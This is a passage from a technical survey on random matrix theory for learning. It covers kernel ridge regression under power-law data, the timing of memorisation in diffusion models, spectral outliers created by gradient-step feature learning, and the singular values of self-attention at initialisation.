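Real data often have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates, which raises the degree of polynomial a kernel can learn. *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* (Wortsman and Loureiro, 2025) studies Gaussian data whose j-th coordinate has variance proportional to j^(−α). For α < 1, the effective dimension D grows like p^(1−α). With n of order p^q, kernel ridge regression can learn some polynomials of degree up to ⌊q/(1 − α)⌋, compared with ⌊q⌋ for isotropic data. For example, the highest degree rises from 1 to 2 when α = 0.5 and q = 1.2.

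Only some polynomials of that degree become learnable. If the variances are scaled to add up to 1, the method learns a product of Hermite polynomials in different coordinates roughly when the product of those coordinates' variances, each raised to the degree of its polynomial, exceeds 1/n. With p = 1,000 and α = 0.5, the first coordinate has variance 1/62 and the last about 1/1,950. A quadratic function of the first coordinate needs on the order of 3,800 points, while the same function of the last coordinate needs on the order of 3.8 million. For isotropic data, either would need about a million.

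Wortsman and Loureiro conclude that isotropic data are the worst case for the highest learnable degree, but the gain from anisotropy depends on whether the target varies along the strong directions. In their simulations with degree-3 targets and p = 100, the error for a target that depends on the first coordinate came close to zero at α = 0.9 but levelled off early for isotropic data. A larger α did not help when the target depended on the last coordinate.

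Their theorem on the error applies only to a kernel built directly from Hermite polynomials, not to general inner-product kernels. For suitable coefficients, this kernel is a Gaussian kernel with a rescaled distance. The theorem also requires α < 1, so that the effective dimension still grows. For α > 1, Wortsman and Loureiro show only that the eigenvalues of a polynomial kernel decay with the same exponent as those of the data, up to logarithms. The exponent of 1.31 that Paquette and colleagues used for their experiments falls in this range.

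Low effective dimension therefore weakens the limit but does not remove it, and may also explain why kernels do well on MNIST. Donhauser and colleagues argue that good performance on MNIST is compatible with their bound, because a linear or low-degree polynomial fit might do just as well on these images.

### Learning and memorising in diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. In training, a network receives noisy copies of the training images and learns to estimate the noise in each copy. If the network learns this task perfectly, the model can only reproduce its training images. In practice, diffusion models first learn to generate new images and begin to memorise much later.

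*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains this delay with the eigenvalues of a kernel matrix. Each of the n training images X_i appears in R noisy copies, √(1 − Δ)·X_i + √Δ·ξ, where ξ is standard normal noise drawn separately for each copy and Δ is the noise variance. The tangent kernel at these nR points determines how a very wide network trains.

Copies of different images are nearly orthogonal, as in El Karoui's theorem. But two copies of the same image have a scaled inner product near 1 − Δ (for images of average variance 1), where f is not close to its tangent line at 0. The linear approximation therefore needs an additional matrix with entries 1 for copies of the same image and 0 elsewhere. Matching the entries gives its coefficient:

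μ = f(1 − Δ) − f(0) − f'(0)(1 − Δ).

The identity term now has the remaining coefficient, υ − μ. For the exponential kernel with Δ = 0.18, the original shift υ ≈ 0.718 splits into μ ≈ 0.45 for the image and υ − μ ≈ 0.27 for the individual copy.

When n is much larger than p, the spectrum contains two groups of p eigenvalues. The first group is of order nR/p, and its eigenvectors are projections of the noisy images onto the principal directions of the data. The second is of order R, and its eigenvectors contain the differences between the noises added to the same image. The remaining eigenvalues do not affect the network's estimate. With the exponential kernel, isotropic data, Δ = 0.18, R = 4 and n = 100p, the first group lies near 400 and the second near 0.5, so gradient descent fits the first group about 800 times as fast as the second. In general, the time before memorisation grows in proportion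 to n/p. Urfin and colleagues derive the spectrum with the replica method, a heuristic technique from statistical physics, and the result agrees with their simulations.

Interpolation is harmful here because, as the penalty tends to zero, the predictions keep a systematic error that does not shrink as n/p grows. This error does vanish with the best penalty or with early stopping. It arises because the target, −ξ/√Δ, changes between two copies of the same image with slope −1/Δ (about −5.6 for Δ = 0.18), whereas the correct overall slope for isotropic normal data of variance 1 is −1. Fitting the second group pulls the network's estimate towards the steeper slope, however many images there are. This group does not exist when each image has only one copy.

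When n is between p^k and p^(k+1), the first group splits into one subgroup for each degree up to k. The network learns these degrees in order, and memorisation again comes last.

Urfin and colleagues tested these predictions on greyscale CelebA faces of 32 by 32 pixels, using the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They kept only the r largest eigenvalues and generated images with the resulting predictor. Plausible faces appeared at a value of r that hardly depended on n, while the predictor began to copy training images at a value that grew in proportion to n. With only 256 training images, copying began before the faces looked plausible. The first group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the predicted p, which they attribute to the strong anisotropy of natural images.

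They also trained a finite network on 256 faces. Its tangent kernel changed during training, but the gap near the n-th eigenvalue persisted. A ridge penalty equal to that eigenvalue kept the share of copied images at zero for 10,000 training steps, compared with about half without the penalty, and did not increase the test error.

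## Does training take a network out of this regime?

Training takes a network out of this regime if it moves the weights far enough to change the kernel. Whether it does depends on the network's width and the step size. The limits for random networks require weights that are independent of the data, but trained weights, and therefore the kernel they produce, depend on the inputs and labels.

Very wide networks are an exception because training hardly changes each neuron's weights. To fit n labels of order one, training must move the vector of predictions a distance of order √n. In the linear approximation, if the eigenvalues of the NTK stay bounded, the weights must therefore move at least order √n in total. If this movement is spread evenly over N neurons, each neuron's weights move about √(n/N), which vanishes when N is much larger than n but not when the two are proportional.

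### A small trained network

Fan and Wang trained a network of the second kind. They drew 1,000 points uniformly from the unit sphere in 800 dimensions and labelled them with a single neuron, y = σ(v·x), where v has length √800. The network had three hidden layers of 800 neurons and no biases. They trained it for 300 passes through the data with Adam, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32 points. The final training error was 10^(−4), and the predictions explained 81 percent of the variance at new points.

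Training extended the bulks of both the conjugate kernel and the NTK and produced large outliers in both. The top two eigenvectors of the trained conjugate kernel accounted for 96 percent of the variance of the training labels, compared with about 0.2 percent expected for two random directions. In a second experiment, training on two classes of CIFAR-10 images changed the conjugate kernel in a similar way.

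The experiment doesn't show that these changes improve predictions. If σ is the rescaled arctangent from their other synthetic test, the nonlinear part of the target accounts for only 4 percent of its variance. Misiakiewicz's error formula then implies that linear ridge regression with the best penalty would explain about 85 percent of the variance at new points, slightly more than the trained network.

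### One small step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) show in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* how a single gradient step can produce an outlier. They study a network with one hidden layer on standard normal data, with n, p and N proportional. The output weights a_j have variance 1/N, so the initial output is close to zero. They freeze these weights, take one gradient step on the first layer, then fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

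With step size η, in their scaling, the weight vector of neuron j changes by approximately

η·a_j·(1/n)·Σ_i y_i σ'(w_j·X_i) X_i.

Replacing σ' by its mean b = E[σ'(ξ)] turns this into ηb·a_j·β̂, where β̂ = X'y/n. Every neuron therefore moves along the same line, by an amount proportional to its output weight. Ba and colleagues prove that this rank-one approximation has a relative error of order at most log²(n)/√n in operator norm. The vector β̂ is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. Suppose the target is a function of β·x with average slope b_*, where β is a unit vector. Then |β̂|² tends to b_*² + v/c, where v is the variance of the labels.

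If η is of order one, the input to each neuron changes by only about 1/√N. But the changes all line up, so the update has an operator norm comparable to that of the initial weight matrix. An outlier appears among the singular values of the weights when

ηb·|β̂| > (N/p)^(1/4).

For example, let N = p and n = 4p, and let both the activation and the target be the rescaled erf, without label noise. The threshold is then η ≈ 0.97. With η = 2, the top singular value is 2.55, while the bulk ends at 2. The squared cosine between the top singular vector and β is 0.60.

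Ba and colleagues conjectured that the conjugate kernel on fresh data has a matching outlier. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, proved this for smooth activations with no quadratic part. Their formulas depend only on the sum of the step sizes, so they also cover any fixed number of small steps. In the example, the kernel's bulk ends near 18.3 and the outlier lies near 25.6. The outlier's eigenvector accounts for about 52 percent of the variance of labels that the gradient step did not use.

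Even so, the trained features remain effectively linear. For odd activations, Ba and colleagues show that after any fixed number of such steps, Gaussian equivalence still gives the test error of ridge regression, with the trained weights in the linear part. The step improves on random features whenever the activation and the target both have a linear part, but the predictor cannot beat the best linear function of the inputs. The improvement vanishes as N/p grows. In simulations, this linear description can fail if training continues longer.

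### Larger steps add powers of the learned direction

After the step, neuron j computes approximately

σ(w_j·x + ηb·a_j·β̂·x),

where w_j is the initial weight vector. Expanding in the second term gives powers of β̂·x. The k-th power adds a rank-one matrix to the features, with norm of order √n·√N·(η/√N)^k. The norm of the untrained feature matrix is of order √n, so the k-th power stands out once η is much larger than N^((k−1)/(2k)). This exponent is 1/4 for the square and 1/3 for the cube, and it approaches 1/2 for high powers.

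Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) make this calculation rigorous in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*. For η of order n^α, with α strictly between (ℓ−1)/(2ℓ) and ℓ/(2ℓ+2), they prove that the feature matrix is close to the untrained one plus the first ℓ rank-one terms. If the first ℓ Hermite coefficients of the activation are nonzero, these terms produce ℓ outliers, whose singular vectors span the powers 1 to ℓ of β̂·x, evaluated at the data points.

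| Step size η | Change in the features | What ridge regression can gain |
|---|---|---|
| order 1 | at most one outlier | a better fit to the linear part |
| n^α, 0 < α < 1/4 | one outlier | a better fit to the linear part |
| n^α, 1/4 < α < 1/3 | two outliers | the quadratic part too |
| n^α, 1/3 < α < 3/8 | three outliers | powers of β̂·x up to the third |
| order √N | outliers and a new bulk | more general functions of β·x |

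The error is constant within each range of α and drops at the boundaries. To test this, Moniri and colleagues compared two targets with the same linear part and the same total variance, one with a quadratic part and the other with noise in its place. With a shifted ReLU, the errors for the two targets began to separate near α = 1/4. But the ranges are narrow at practical sizes. With n = 1,000, as in this simulation, the range for two outliers runs only from η = 5.6 to η = 10.

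All of this requires the target to have a nonzero linear part. For a purely quadratic target, b_* = 0, so β̂ contains only sampling noise and the step does not change the limiting error. Moniri and colleagues also cite a result that, with n proportional to p, such gradient steps can learn only one direction of a target that depends on several.

### The largest useful step

At η of order √N, the input to each neuron changes by order one. Ba and colleagues prove that ridge regression on the trained features can then beat every kernel method that is limited to linear functions. Because the a_j are random, the neurons shift by different amounts. For any shift κ, one can average the neurons that moved by about κ times β·x, which gives the function

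E[σ(κt + ξ)], with t = β·x.

For σ = erf this function is erf(κt/√3), so setting κ = √3 reproduces the target erf(t) exactly. The test error is then at most of order p/n once n/p is large enough. A fixed inner-product kernel in the proportional regime would leave at least 8.6 percent of the target's variance unexplained, however large the ratio n/p.

Ba and colleagues obtain only an upper bound on the error, and it shows an advantage only for some pairs of activation and target. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) gives an exact formula by the heuristic replica method. Its equivalent features are nonlinear in the learned direction, unlike those of an untrained layer. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, prove and extend this result. They assume an odd activation,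 output weights that take finitely many values, and a gradient computed from slightly more than order p data points. (Their learning rate is of order p, which is the same step in a different scaling.)

The step adds outliers and also changes the bulk. Neuron j now computes σ(w_j·x + ζ_j(β·x)), where ζ_j is of order one. For a given data point, the second term is a fixed shift, and the average slope of the activation depends on this shift. For erf, the average slope is 0.65 without a shift and 0.17 with a shift of 2, which nearly saturates most neurons. The linear weight therefore differs between data points, and no single multiple of the Gram matrix fits them all. Dandi and colleagues derive the Stieltjes transform of the new bulk. In their example with ReLU neurons and a sine target, the bulk is wider and has a longer tail than before the step, and outliers of order p lie beyond it.

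They also find that the number of distinct values among the output weights ζ_j limits what the network can learn. If all the ζ_j are equal, an erf network can express only multiples of a single S-shaped function of β·x. With two different values, it can also express functions that rise and fall. In a test with ReLU neurons and a tanh target, using two or four values instead of one clearly reduced the error.

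### Outliers in a deep random network

An outlier can also come from structure in the data, such as classes with different means. Wang and colleagues track such outliers through a deep network with random weights. Their conditions are close to those of Fan and Wang's theorem, but the data points must be more nearly orthogonal, and the activation must have a linear part and no quadratic part. Without a linear part, outliers of bounded size do not pass to the next layer, and a quadratic part can add uninformative outliers.

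Suppose the kernel at one layer has an outlier λ. The random layer first maps it to L = b²λ + 1 − b², as it does every other eigenvalue. Let ν be the distribution of the bulk after the same map. The next conjugate kernel then has an outlier at

L·(1 + (n/N)·∫ t dν(t)/(L − t)),

provided that (n/N)·∫ t² dν(t)/(L − t)² is below 1. Otherwise the outlier disappears into the bulk.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with 5,000 points in 15,000 dimensions, layers of 15,000 neurons, an arctangent activation and three signals of different strengths. The formulas give the following outliers for this setting.

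| Signal strength | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.42 | 5.68 | 5.96 |
| 1.18 | 2.97 | 3.59 | none |
| 1.0 | 2.67 | none | none |

The strongest outlier grows, but its eigenvector becomes less informative. The squared cosine between this eigenvector and the true class vector falls from 0.90 at the input to 0.80 and then 0.70. Sampling noise in the finite layers causes this drop, which is smaller when the layers are wider.

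Training can reverse the decline. In a simulation with tanh layers and two classes, Wang and colleagues trained all the layers for 50 gradient steps, and the alignment could then increase with depth. Their theorem about trained weights covers only one hidden layer, so it does not explain this result.

### Many steps and many outputs

Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, follow the weight matrices of deep networks over many training steps. At each step, each training example adds a rank-one term to a weight matrix. These terms depend on the initial weights, so the standard formulas for adding an independent low-rank matrix do not apply. Lauditi et al. instead use a method from statistical physics to derive a condition for when an outlier leaves the bulk.

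The maximal-update scaling divides the network's output by N instead of √N, so each neuron has to move by order one. If the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed as N grows, the bulk of the spectrum stays where it was and only outliers appear. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved this way, with similar outliers at widths from 256 to 2,048. In deep linear networks, the time at which an outlier appears varies much less with width in this scaling than in the NTK scaling.

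A small number of outliers is a reasonable picture for a network that learns a few directions, but not for a language model or other networks trained on tasks with many outputs. Lauditi and colleagues found that the whole bulk changed shape in ImageNet classification and language modelling, and they reproduced this effect in a linear model where the number of outputs grows with the width.

Other recent work also finds that training produces outliers. In a simulation with 1,000 input dimensions, *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a top eigenvalue of 63.3 after several steps of stochastic gradient descent, whereas the initial bulk ended at 4. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that one step adds a rank-one term aligned with the target to every layer's kernel and that the effect is stronger in deeper layers.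 With a small ridge penalty, this learning reduces the bias of the predictions but increases their variance.

*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) compares the eigenvalues of the kernel's integral operator before and after learning. It proves that each eigenvalue keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original size, so learning does not eliminate the weaker features. The paper also concludes that the eigenvalues decay at the same rate as before, but its upper bound contains an added constant ε, so it is uninformative for eigenvalues smaller than ε.

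### Attention at initialisation

An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, also applies a nonlinear function to inner products. It multiplies n input vectors, called tokens, by two weight matrices to get a query and a key for each token. The score S_ij is the scaled inner product of query i and key j. The layer then replaces each score with e^(βS_ij) and divides every row by its sum.

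Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, prove a limit for the singular values of this matrix. They assume random normal weights, orthonormal tokens, a fixed β, and proportional growth of n, the token dimension and the key dimension. The largest singular value tends to 1, and its direction is close to the all-ones vector. Almost all the others are of order 1/√n. After multiplication by √n, they have the same limiting distribution as the singular values of

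(βS + √(e^(β²) − 1 − β²)·W)/√n,

where W has independent standard normal entries. This is another linear part plus noise, as in Cheng and Singer's limit, because the exponential acts on scores of order one. The row sums are all close to the same constant, so dividing by them has little effect. For β = 1, the linear part has 58 percent of the variance, and for β = 2 only 7 percent.

An earlier model assumed that the entries of the attention matrix were independent before row normalisation, which led to a Marchenko-Pastur law for the squared singular values. Hayase and colleagues show that the limit is different because the score matrix is a product of two random matrices, so its entries depend on one another. Their theorem does not determine whether a few singular values lie between the bulk and the largest one. *Bulk-edge sticking beyond the Perron mode in Gaussian softmax attention* (2026)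 finds that, in the same model, the top singular values from the second largest onwards stay at the edge of the bulk. Both results are for random weights, so an outlier that appears between the bulk and the largest singular value during training would have to come from what the layer has learned or from structure in the tokens.
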